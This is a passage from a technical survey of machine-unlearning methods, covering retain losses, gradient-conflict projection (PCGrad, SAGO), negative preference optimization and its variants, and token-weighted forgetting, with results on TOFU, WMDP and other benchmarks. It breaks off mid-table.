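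In language models, the damage also clusters around the target. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The benchmark's own unlearning method later became known as RMU. The table compares it with SCRUB after both had tried to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an open language model. Apart from the last row, the figures are percentages of correct answers, and the subject exams are parts of MMLU:

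| Test | Original | RMU | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 43.4 |
| Dangerous cybersecurity | 42.9 | 24.9 | 37.3 |
| Virology exam | 52.4 | 22.9 | 41.0 |
| Computer security exam | 63.0 | 50.0 | 62.0 |
| College biology exam | 65.3 | 64.6 | 53.5 |
| College computer science exam | 50.0 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Quality of conversation, out of 10 | 7.33 | 7.20 | 1.43 |

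RMU lowered the overall MMLU score by only 1.5 points, but the virology score dropped to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Computer security lost 13 points, while college biology was almost unchanged. A developer might accept losing some virology knowledge for safety, but a medical student using the model could not tell from the overall score that it had been lost. SCRUB spread its damage more widely, removed less of the dangerous knowledge and left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

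*RippleBench* (2025) measured how far such damage extends. It sorted questions by their distance from the dangerous biology topics and tested a Llama 3 model on them after different unlearning methods. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions close to those topics and, for nearly all the methods, recovered with distance. Accuracy also fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on questions about the same topics in a different form, which is another case of narrow forgetting. *PreUnlearn* (2026) scores the forget set, closely related passages and distant subjects separately to make such patterns visible.

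Evidence from *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) is consistent with the idea that damage spreads through shared weights. Before unlearning, language models recalled a fact better if it had many strong connections to other facts, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other outputs, the correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, and the best-connected facts were the least likely to survive. The paper's explanation is that ascent on many related facts repeatedly changes the weights they share. The negative correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.25, and they concern facts in the forget set, but a retained fact that relies on the same weights would be vulnerable in the same way.

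### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

TOFU and many similar benchmarks test unlearning on invented facts that the model learned in fine-tuning. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), who study models that take both pictures and text, argue that such facts are easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, so these benchmarks may understate the damage.

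If fine-tuning added a fact to a model, restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes it without losing any knowledge from pretraining.

For a fact from pretraining there are no earlier weights to return to. Chew and colleagues prove a minimum cost under three assumptions:

1. Moving the weights a distance $d$ changes the score on the target fact by at most $Kd$. To lower that score by $\gamma$, the weights must therefore move at least $\gamma/K$.
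2. Pretraining has left little room for improvement on other knowledge, so to a first approximation the same move can raise the score on that knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$.
3. Every move also costs other knowledge at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2$.

The cost of moving a distance $d$ is then at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$. Putting in the smallest possible distance, $\gamma/K$, gives

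$$\text{loss of other knowledge} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive if $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. With $K = 2$, $\mu = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$, for example, lowering the target score by 1 costs at least 0.05, and lowering it by 2 costs at least 0.30.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which means that changing the weights in any direction would harm other knowledge. This is close to assuming the entanglement that the argument is about. Chew and colleagues call the assumption strong and describe the result as conditional.

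The first half is also weaker than it seems, because the proof counts only losses of what the pretrained model already knew. Restoring the pretrained weights would remove the TOFU authors in the forget set, but also all the authors the model should keep. Removing one fine-tuned author while keeping another can still badly damage the model, as the collapses on TOFU show.

Experiments by Chew and colleagues support part of the argument. They show that pretrained knowledge takes longer to remove, but not directly that removing the same amount of it does more damage. The researchers compared real faces and landmarks, which the models knew from pretraining, with invented ones added by fine-tuning. When they unlearned both with negative preference optimization under identical settings, performance on the invented ones fell sharply within the first epoch, while performance on the real ones fell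 much more slowly. The gap was smaller when they averaged over eight methods, because some methods removed almost nothing and others destroyed the model.

Results on real concepts show how large the damage can be. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, tested on pictures it had not seen before, descent-ascent cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about forgotten concepts from 75% to 4%, but it also cut accuracy for retained concepts from 72% to 48%. Accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained concepts rose from 40% to 55%, presumably because the method trains on such questions. Descent-ascent still ranked first of the nine methods on this model. Before tuning, many settings harmed retained concepts as much as forgotten ones.

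### Repeated requests

Deletion requests usually arrive one at a time, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, simulated this with five requests in a row, each to remove four TOFU authors from Phi-1.5. They used an extended version of TOFU's model utility score, which began at 0.52:

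| Requests completed | Descent-ascent | Negative preference optimization with a retain loss | ALKN, their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

All three methods look acceptable after one request, but the damage then grows faster than the number of requests. Negative preference optimization, for example, lost 0.04 on the first request and 0.12 on the fifth.

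Wuerkaixi and colleagues attribute the growing harm from each successive request to a second process, which they call cascading degradation. Removing the first authors also makes the model less sure about authors due to be removed later, because the questions about them are so similar. When those later authors are removed, the procedure applies its full strength to facts that the model has already half forgotten, and removes more than intended. With descent-ascent, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.57 for the first group of authors after their removal, but only 0.10 for the fifth. The experimenters considered 0.35 sufficient, so the model forgot too little about the first group and too much about the fifth.

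To check whether order matters, they also removed each group separately from the original model, until the model had forgotten it to a similar degree. Utility fell less than when the same group was removed later in a sequence, and the difference was larger for groups further along in the sequence.

ALKN subtracts an update instead of using gradient ascent. It sets weaker targets for facts that the model has partly forgotten, and it is designed to change different weights for each request. Without the weaker targets, the model's final utility fell from 0.45 to 0.34, and the model forgot the last group more than necessary.

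The requests were harder to separate when the experimenters made Llama 2 forget three Harry Potter books one after another. After negative preference optimization with a retain loss, the model's output had no overlap with the correct text on either the retained data or a broad sample of general knowledge. ALKN preserved much more, but overlap on the retained data still fell by a third, from 0.69 to 0.46.

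## Adding a loss on retained data

The commonest way to limit this damage is to train on retained examples during unlearning. The developer minimises a sum of two terms:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In descent-ascent, the forget term is the negative of the loss on the forget set. The retain term, weighted by $\lambda$, rises when the model gets worse on retained data. It acts as a regulariser, a term that restricts how a model can change while it learns something else. Many other unlearning methods use a different forget term but keep a similar retain term.

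### Correct answers or original answers

The retain term is usually either cross-entropy on retained examples, which rewards correct answers, or the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the current model's.

Suppose the original model gives a retained cat picture a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.08 for "dog", and a few steps of ascent change these to 0.70 and 0.27. Cross-entropy pushes the "cat" logit up with a strength of $1 - 0.70 = 0.30$, and keeps raising the probability past 0.90 towards 1. The KL term pushes the logit up with a strength of $0.90 - 0.70 = 0.20$, and stops once the original probabilities are restored.

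The KL term therefore preserves the original model's whole output on the example, including its uncertainty and mistakes. This is a drawback if the forget set caused them. For example, if mislabelled pictures in the forget set led the model to mistake cats for dogs, the KL term preserves that confusion, though retraining might have removed it. Cross-entropy preserves only the correct answer and can improve on the original model. But it also encourages the model to memorise the retained pictures, which is how Hayes and colleagues explained the loss of privacy for those pictures after descent-ascent.

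Computing the KL term requires a copy of the original model but no labels. Its gradient is zero at the start of fine-tuning, when the model being trained is identical to the original, so it can only pull the model back after the forget term has changed it.

KL divergence also depends on the order of the two models. SCRUB (Kurmanji et al., 2023) uses $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{current})$, which becomes large when the current model stops giving answers that were likely under the original. *MAAT* (2026) uses the reverse order, which mainly penalises new answers that were unlikely under the original.

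### SCRUB's alternating epochs

SCRUB combines both retain losses. If $d(x)$ is the KL divergence between the original and current outputs on example $x$, it minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retain}} d(x_r) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{\text{retain}} \ell(x_r, y_r) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{\text{forget}} d(x_f)$$

where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the numbers of retained and forgotten examples, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The first term keeps the outputs on retained data close to the original ones, the second is cross-entropy on the same data, and the third pushes the outputs on the forget set away from the original ones. If the original model was almost certain of the correct answer, $d(x_f)$ is nearly the same as the cross-entropy loss. The third term is then close to plain gradient ascent and has no stopping point either.

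Kurmanji and colleagues first tried the third term alone, which reduced performance on retained data as well as on the forget set. They then minimised all three terms together, but the loss oscillated because steps that moved the model away from the original on some pictures interfered with keeping it close on others.

SCRUB alternates between one epoch of training on the forget set and one on the retain set, and repeats this a few times. It can finish with extra retain epochs to recover any performance still lost on retained data. The learning rate is also cut to a tenth after some epochs, which the SCRUB paper describes as crucial for controlling oscillation during training.

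Forget and retain epochs can contain very different numbers of updates. To make a ResNet forget 100 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, Kurmanji and colleagues used batches of 16 pictures to forget or 64 to retain, with one update per batch. A forget epoch therefore has 7 updates and a retain epoch has 624. They chose the batch sizes partly to control this ratio, so batch size acts as another weight on the retain loss. Half of their twelve experiments had no repair epochs beyond the regular retain epochs, while three had five. Repair epochs may not be enough, since Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' 14-point example shows that later training cannot always undo the damage.

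### Setting the balance

The forget term often needs a very small weight. In their version of descent-ascent, Kurmanji and colleagues multiplied the average retain loss by $\beta$ and the average forget loss by $1-\beta$, and found that training quickly "exploded" when $\beta$ was small. With 25 pictures to forget and 475 to keep, they used $\beta = 0.95$, which gives every picture equal weight because $0.95/475$ and $0.05/25$ are both 0.002. On the full CIFAR-10 they used $\beta = 0.9999$, so with 100 pictures to forget, each has about a twenty-fifth of the weight of a retained picture.

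Such values come from trial and error. *Unlearning That Lasts* found that a higher learning rate or a larger weight on the forget loss easily lowers accuracy on the forget set but often breaks a language model. A method tested at a single setting can therefore look safe just because it hardly forgets. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tuning the weights until the methods forget about equally before comparing what they retain.

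Another way to set the balance is to take smaller steps on the forget set. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) update the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{retain}} + c\,\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{forget}}$$

with $c = 0.01$. (Their full method can also mix random noise into the weights.) With plain gradient descent, this is the same as setting $\lambda = 100$. In their experiments, however, the retain updates used Adam, which rescales gradients, and the forget updates did not, so the actual movements were not in a ratio of 100 to 1.

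They also prove a limit on the harm for a simplified case with a convex loss, which has no local minima to get stuck in. Without noise, after $t$ steps the retain loss exceeds its minimum by at most

$$LD\,e^{-\mu t/\beta} + \frac{2L^2}{\beta}\left(c + \frac{c^2}{4}\right)$$

Here $L$ is an upper limit on the size of the gradients, $D$ is an upper limit on the distance the weights can move, and $\mu$ and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight above) are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. The first part shrinks as training continues. The second part does not, and it is about 125 times as large at $c = 1$ as at $c = 0.01$. The proof includes this error only once, although every step adds to it. The second part should therefore be up to $\beta/\mu$ times as large, but it still grows with $c$ in the same way.

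Tran and Woo tested the method on TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes, with a random 30% of the training pictures to forget:

| Model | Retained pictures correct | Forgotten pictures correct | Test pictures correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 93.0% | 47.0% | 54.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 88.8% | 60.9% | 56.2% |
| SCRUB | 90.9% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
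| Smaller steps on the forget set, no noise | 91.6% | 54.7% | 54.1% |

Small ascent steps came closest to the retrained model in all three columns, but they still left accuracy on the pictures in the forget set almost 8 points too high. SCRUB forgot even less than retain-only training, perhaps because its forget updates ran for only two epochs.

### When the two gradients conflict

Changing the weight on the forget gradient does not change its direction. Let $g_r$ be the gradient of the retain loss and $g_f$ the gradient of the forget term. Because the forget term already has its sign flipped, the two gradients conflict when their dot product $g_f \cdot g_r$ is negative, meaning the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. According to *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026), this dot product determines the smallest possible drop in performance on retained data for a given amount of forgetting.

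A model with two weights might have $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (-7, 4)$. Their dot product is $-14 + 4 = -10$, and the angle between them is about 124 degrees. Descent-ascent with equal weights adds them to get $(-5, 5)$ and steps in the opposite direction. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ changes the retain loss by $-\eta\, g_r \cdot (-5, 5) = +5\eta$, so the model gets worse on retained data even though the update includes the retain gradient.

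PCGrad, a 2020 technique for training one model on several tasks, removes the conflicting part of a gradient. For unlearning, if the dot product is negative, it replaces $g_f$ with

$$\tilde g_f = g_f - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r = (-7, 4) + \frac{10}{5}(2, 1) = (-3, 6)$$

This vector is perpendicular to $g_r$, since $-6 + 6 = 0$. Adding $g_r$ gives $(-1, 7)$, and a step in the opposite direction to this sum lowers the retain loss by $5\eta$.

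SAGO, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in April 2026, gives retention even more priority by comparing the gradients one weight at a time. If they have opposite signs for a weight, SAGO uses only the retain gradient for it. If they have the same sign, it uses only the forget gradient. In the example, the signs differ for the first weight and match for the second, so the combined gradient is $(2, 4)$:

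| Method | Combined gradient | Change in retain loss | Change in forget term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent-ascent | $(-5, 5)$ | $+5\eta$ | $-55\eta$ |
| PCGrad | $(-1, 7)$ | $-5\eta$ | $-35\eta$ |
| SAGO | $(2, 4)$ | $-8\eta$ | $-2\eta$ |

A more negative number in the last column means more forgetting. PCGrad keeps most of the forgetting while improving performance on the retained data. It still moves the first weight against the retain gradient, because $-1$ and $2$ have opposite signs. SAGO never does this, but it produces almost no forgetting in the example.

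If the gradients are exactly opposite, projection removes the entire forget gradient and forgetting stops. *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery* (2025) therefore projects only when the conflict exceeds a tolerance. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) found that projection rarely stops forgetting in practice. Stopping is sometimes correct, however. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the forgotten and retained examples are identical, so projection cancels the forget gradient and the weight stays at 1.75, the value retraining would give.

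How often the forget and retain gradients conflict depends on the task. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) found little connection between the two gradients for forgetting a whole class, but a strong connection for random forget sets and TOFU.

### SAGO on dangerous knowledge

Xiao and colleagues tested the methods on WMDP, the benchmark of dangerous knowledge, with Zephyr-7B as the model and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. They removed the biology and cybersecurity knowledge in separate runs and measured general ability with MMLU. The numbers are percentages of correct answers, and guessing gives 25%:

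| Method | Dangerous biology | MMLU after removing biology | Dangerous cybersecurity | MMLU after removing cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.4 | 26.6 |
| Descent-ascent (GradDiff) | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 |
| Descent-ascent with PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 |
| Descent-ascent with SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 |

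The retain loss prevented most of the damage in the cybersecurity test but almost none in the biology test, where MMLU accuracy fell to chance level. PCGrad recovered 28 points of that accuracy, and SAGO recovered about one more. SAGO also beat PCGrad on MMLU with two other forget losses, but by at most 1.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from removing conflict between the forget and retain gradients, rather than from SAGO's particular rule for doing so.

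The earlier method *GRU* (2025) also used projection for unlearning, but treated all the weights as one long vector. Xiao and colleagues apply the projection to each component of the network separately, which raised MMLU in the biology test from 51.0 to 53.0.

They also argue that SAGO's update always points closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's does. This held on average in the cybersecurity test, where the cosine between the update and the retain gradient averaged 0.57 for SAGO and 0.52 for PCGrad (1 means the same direction). But it does not always hold, because SAGO drops the components of the retain gradient that have the same sign as the forget gradient's. For example, if the retain gradient is $g_r = (1, 1, 1)$ and the forget gradient is $g_f = (-0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, the cosine is 0.98 for PCGrad and 0.69 for SAGO.

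SAGO's lead over RMU on WMDP may partly reflect tuning. RMU scored only 50.1 on MMLU in SAGO's biology test, but in the WMDP paper it lost less than two points after removing both biology and cybersecurity from the same model. *SHRED* (2026) searched the forget texts for long words from the correct answers and found a match for only 46% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of those matches were coincidental. A model retrained without those texts could probably still answer many of the questions, so a score near 25% may mean that unlearning removed more than the texts had taught.

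Closely related facts remained hard to protect. On the RWKU benchmark, the task was to forget 50 famous people. The overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on neighbouring facts fell from 85.1 to 15.5 with descent-ascent, 18.8 with PCGrad and 32.1 with SAGO. SAGO with a different forget loss gave the best result, 56.9.

### Choosing the retained examples

A retain loss mainly preserves performance on data that resembles the retain set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reported difficulty using WikiText and WMDP's retain texts, especially in biology, because models could reach a low loss on their training objectives and still fail. It converted the benchmark's texts into questions and answers, and used a retain set of half retain questions and half WikiText. This may explain why descent-ascent failed in the biology test, since predicting encyclopedia text well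 does not guarantee that a model can still answer exam questions.

In *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing retained data about related subjects with general Wikipedia text slightly lowered the score on related facts with both retain losses, from 0.584 to 0.564 with cross-entropy and from 0.616 to 0.603 with KL divergence. The forgetting scores changed by less than 0.01.

The number of examples seems to matter less. *RA²* (2026) cut its retain set from 500 WikiText passages to 25, repeating them to keep the amount of training the same. The MMLU score was 56.6 with all 500 passages, 52.9 with 250, and 56.0 with 25. The score did not decline steadily as the set shrank, and it varied more between subsets than it did between SAGO and PCGrad, where SAGO led.

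Researchers disagree about which kind of similarity matters most. Chang and Lee (2025) conclude in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* that similar sentence structure may matter more than a shared subject. If a model must forget the historian Benedetto Varchi's birth date, training it on other people's birth dates might therefore help more than training it on facts about Florence, his birthplace.

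*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2025) compared retain sets for making Llama 3.1 forget 20 little-known people from Wikipedia. One retain set covered things directly connected to those people, such as Florence for Varchi, and another covered people with the same profession. Both also included general knowledge. When descent-ascent used the directly connected facts, the model forgot more, but its utility fell below 0.20 for ten of the 20 people. With people of the same profession, the model forgot slightly less and its utility stayed as high as 0.65, compared with 0.73 before unlearning.

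Bushipaka and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of retained data, but their evidence is mixed. The combination did not improve utility with descent-ascent, though it did with two other forget losses. The retain sets also differed in size, and the procedure paired every retained question with a forgotten one, so a larger retain set meant more forgetting steps.

The same problem affects the finding that using equal numbers of forgotten and retained questions works badly. With 98 of each, the model saw 392 forgotten questions over four epochs, counting repeats, compared with 7,204 when each epoch covered all 1,801 retained questions. When one of the equal-number runs was extended to 100 epochs, the model forgot well and kept its utility.

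Another option is to search for the retained examples closest to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich describe two ways to do this using the network's internal representations. The faster one compares every retained example with the average of the forget set. If the forget set contains several distinct groups, that average may resemble none of them, so Dolgova and Stich suggest finding neighbours for each forgotten example separately. For 500 forgotten and 49,500 retained pictures, the separate searches take about 25 million comparisons instead of 49,500. *GRACE* (2026) selects examples by their gradients instead.

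But protecting examples that closely resemble the forget set can interfere with forgetting. When Cheng and colleagues included the sibling classes in the first stage of their method, the model still recognised 7% of the training pictures it was supposed to forget.

Including close examples in the retained data also doesn't guarantee that the model will still answer them correctly. SUITE's training data contains retained questions from the tier closest to each topic. But when Peleg and colleagues removed Steve Jobs's medical history along with the other three topics, accuracy on that tier fell from 52% to 28% with either descent-ascent or negative preference optimization. On the five most distant tiers, which were not in the training data, accuracy fell only from 78% to 71% and 73%, respectively.

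### Missing data and missing targets

Developers often cannot use the full retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* lists storage, privacy and access as obstacles, and uses a mixture of related examples and WikiText instead. Even a small retain set takes time to collect, which *CURaTE* (2026) describes as a serious problem when deletions must be immediate. The four benchmarks in *CURaTE* used between 150 and 3,800 retained examples each.

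If the original retained data is no longer available, a similar collection may have to replace it. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) trained on retained questions from language science and tested on those from social science, and vice versa. After four rounds of unlearning, its method averaged 0.81 on a combined score for forgetting and retention, compared with 0.69 for the best alternative. *GUARD* (2025) used GPT-4 to write a substitute retain set, but only to estimate how much each forgotten example affects retained data. Any retain loss in those experiments still used the real data.

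Even the complete retain set would not show how the model should treat the forgotten examples. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 pictures in each of two classes, trained a small ResNet on them, and then unlearned the mislabelled pictures. These are the average errors for the two classes over three runs:

| Model | Error on retained pictures | Error on test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.0% |
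| Retrained from scratch | 0% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set only | 0% | 52.0% |
| Descent-ascent | 0% | 47.5% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 19.0% |

All five models are perfect on the retained pictures, so a developer who looked only at retained data could not tell them apart, even though they differ greatly in how much of the confusion remains.

The retain loss gives some indirect guidance. If the model has to forget an ordinary picture of a cat, training on similar cats raises its probability of "cat" again, as retraining would. But how far it rises depends on $\lambda$, the step sizes and the length of the run, and the developer can't use the retrained model's prediction to set them. For the hairless cat in a knitted costume, few retained pictures are similar enough to counteract the forget term, so it can keep raising the loss past the retrained model's level.

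## Forget losses that weaken as forgetting proceeds

A retain loss can only counteract the forget term. Other methods change the forget term itself, so that its gradient is large while the model still assigns an answer high probability and shrinks as that probability falls. The best known is negative preference optimization (NPO), which *Negative Preference Optimization* proposed in 2024 as a replacement for gradient ascent in language models.

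NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and compares both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the original model. In unlearning, the forgotten answer is the rejected one and there is no preferred answer. Dropping the preferred answer from DPO's formula leaves

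$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + r^{b}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and $b$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss approaches zero as $r$ does and can't go lower, whereas the objective of gradient ascent has no minimum.

The original probability is a constant, so the gradient of $r^b$ is $b\,r^b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, and

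$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\cdot\frac{b\,r^b}{1+r^b}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{2r^b}{1+r^b}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last part, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, is the gradient that plain ascent uses. NPO therefore takes the same steps as ascent, multiplied by a damping factor that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With $b = 0.1$ it behaves like this:

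| Fall in the answer's log-probability | Damping factor | Steps needed under ascent | Steps needed under NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10 | about 14 |
| 50 | 0.013 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 0.00009 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The step counts assume that each undamped step lowers the log-probability by 1. They show the same contrast as the paper's theorem for logistic regression, in which the weights drift linearly under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO, so the drift under NPO becomes very slow but never stops. A smaller $b$ delays the damping. As $b$ approaches zero, the factor stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

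AdamW's rescaling largely cancels a damping factor that shrinks for every example at once. The damping then mainly affects the balance between examples, and between the forget loss and the retain loss.

### NPO on TOFU

The paper's main evidence comes from Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, averaged over five runs. When the model had to forget two authors, all three versions of NPO achieved nearly perfect forget quality. With ten authors, only versions of NPO passed the 0.05 threshold. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain loss passed while keeping most of the model's utility. Forget quality also levelled off after several epochs, instead of peaking and crashing as it did under ascent, so the result depended less on when the run stopped.

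With 40 or 60 authors to forget, NPO with a retain loss was again the only method to pass. With 100 authors, it scored about 0.001 until the experimenters raised the weight on the retain loss to 5. With 180 authors, nine tenths of the data, a weight of 12 was enough to pass. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both of these last two cases.

A stronger retain loss could also improve forgetting. With 20 authors, forget quality rose as the retain weight went from 0 to 2, but was lower at 5. The paper suggests that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives a fluent wrong answer, as the retrained model does.

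These comparisons use the epoch with the highest forget quality for each method, and nobody can find that epoch without a retrained model.

### Dropping the reference model

NPO's damping factor depends on the probability of the whole answer, so it shrinks too early on long answers. If every token becomes 61% as likely as before, each token's log-probability falls by 0.5. The log-probability of a five-token answer then falls by 2.5, and its damping factor at $b = 0.1$ is 0.88. For a 50-token answer, the log-probability falls by 25 and the factor is only 0.15, although the change per token is the same.

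NPO also gives every answer a factor of 1 at the start, whether the model has memorised the answer or barely knows it.

SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), changes both by adapting *SimPO* (2024), a version of preference optimization that averages log-probability over tokens and needs no reference model. Keeping only SimPO's term for the rejected answer gives

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{b}\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma} q^{b}\right), \qquad q = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

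where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $q$ is a typical token's probability (the geometric mean) and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. With $\gamma = 0$, the factor on the ascent gradient is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^b}{1+q^b}$$

At $b = 2.5$, the second part starts at 0.87 for an answer with $q = 0.9$ and at 0.09 for one with $q = 0.3$. SimNPO therefore puts less weight on answers that were already unlikely under the model, without needing a second copy of the model in memory.

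To test the effect of length separately, *Simplicity Prevails* let $b$ go to zero, which removes the damping and leaves descent-ascent with the loss on each forgotten answer divided by the answer's length. On TOFU with ten authors, this had much better forget quality than ordinary descent-ascent, so correcting for length helps even without damping.

### Weighting individual tokens

Both methods still apply one factor to a whole answer. In "The author's full name is Hsiao Yun-Hwa", the model only needs to forget the name. Any language model should assign a high probability to "is" after "full name", and making it unlikely damages the model's ability to write ordinary English.

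*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) used products of gradients to track how each step of plain gradient ascent affected forgotten and retained data, and found that it harmed both to a similar degree. To address this, the paper proposes weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which multiplies each token's gradient by $p^b$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. The weight approaches zero as the token becomes unlikely.

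SatImp, from *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025), uses $p^{b_1}(1-p)^{b_2}$. The extra part spares tokens that the model is almost sure of, on the theory that these often follow from grammar. With all the exponents set to 1, the weights are:

| Token's probability | Plain ascent | WGA | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
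| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

But a memorised name can also have a probability of 0.99. *Learning What to Forget* (June 2026) scored several weightings on how well they matched labels marking the tokens that carry the fact, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. WGA's weighting scored 33, so it tended to favour the wrong tokens. The importance weighting, which favours tokens the model is less sure of, scored about 67.

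The paper's own method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the weights and scored 75. It treats a token as part of the fact if the model can make that token unlikely and still do well on retained data. Checking this one token at a time would take a separate training run for each, so ATWU trains a small scorer alongside the model:

$$g = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the token, $w$ is a learned vector, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1. Every token's score starts at one half. Training alternates between updating the model with the scores fixed and updating the scorer with the model fixed. Two penalties push the scores towards 0 or 1 and hold their average near a chosen share of the tokens. Without them, the scorer could give every token the same score.

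The paper proves that an idealised version of this procedure selects only the tokens that carry the fact, provided that the model can forget those tokens, but not the others, with almost no loss of performance on retained data. Real text rarely meets this condition.

ATWU's forget loss is based on $p^b \log p$, which has its minimum at $p = e^{-1/b}$. With $b = 7$, the paper's chosen setting for TOFU, the minimum for a token with a score of 1 would be at 0.87, so minimizing the loss as written would cause little forgetting. This seems inconsistent with the paper's results. The code may treat $p^b$ as a fixed weight when it computes the gradient, in which case the probability can keep falling.

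An experiment with Llama-3.2-1B and 20 TOFU authors separated the choice of tokens from the shape of the loss. A judge model scored answers to paraphrased questions, and the columns show how much those scores fell:

| Choice of tokens | Forget loss | Fall on forgotten authors | Fall on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (WGA) | Damped | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Correct labels | Plain ascent | 47.4% | 7.9% |
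| Correct labels | Damped | 90.2% | 3.9% |
| Learned scores | Plain ascent | 31.0% | 3.8% |
| Learned scores | Damped | 61.9% | 3.4% |
| Learned scores | ATWU's full version | 84.4% | 6.3% |

Labels marking exactly which tokens to forget were of little use with plain ascent, which did about as well with them as WGA did without them. With a damped loss, the same labels nearly doubled the forgetting and halved the harm. The full version of ATWU also puts the score into the exponent, which reduces the updates on tokens with uncertain scores.

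The scorer needs a reasonable amount of data. With only two authors to forget, ATWU's drop on forgotten authors exceeded its drop on retained ones by 29.5 points, compared with 72.2 points for DPO.

### JensUn's bounded loss

All these losses make the old answer less likely without choosing what should replace it. JensUn, which *Unlearning That Lasts* introduced in 2025, trains the model to answer "No idea", repeated or cut to the length of the forgotten answer. It measures the distance to that target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with average $M$,

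$$\text{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

which never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69. The retain loss is the same divergence between the original and current models' outputs on retained questions.

Ordinary training towards "No idea", which minimises a KL divergence, can't run away either. The paper's case for JensUn rests on what happens in the first few steps. If the model gives the target token a probability of $q$, the total size of the gradient over the logits is $2(1-q)$ for KL and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ for the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

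| Probability of the target token | KL gradient | Jensen–Shannon gradient |
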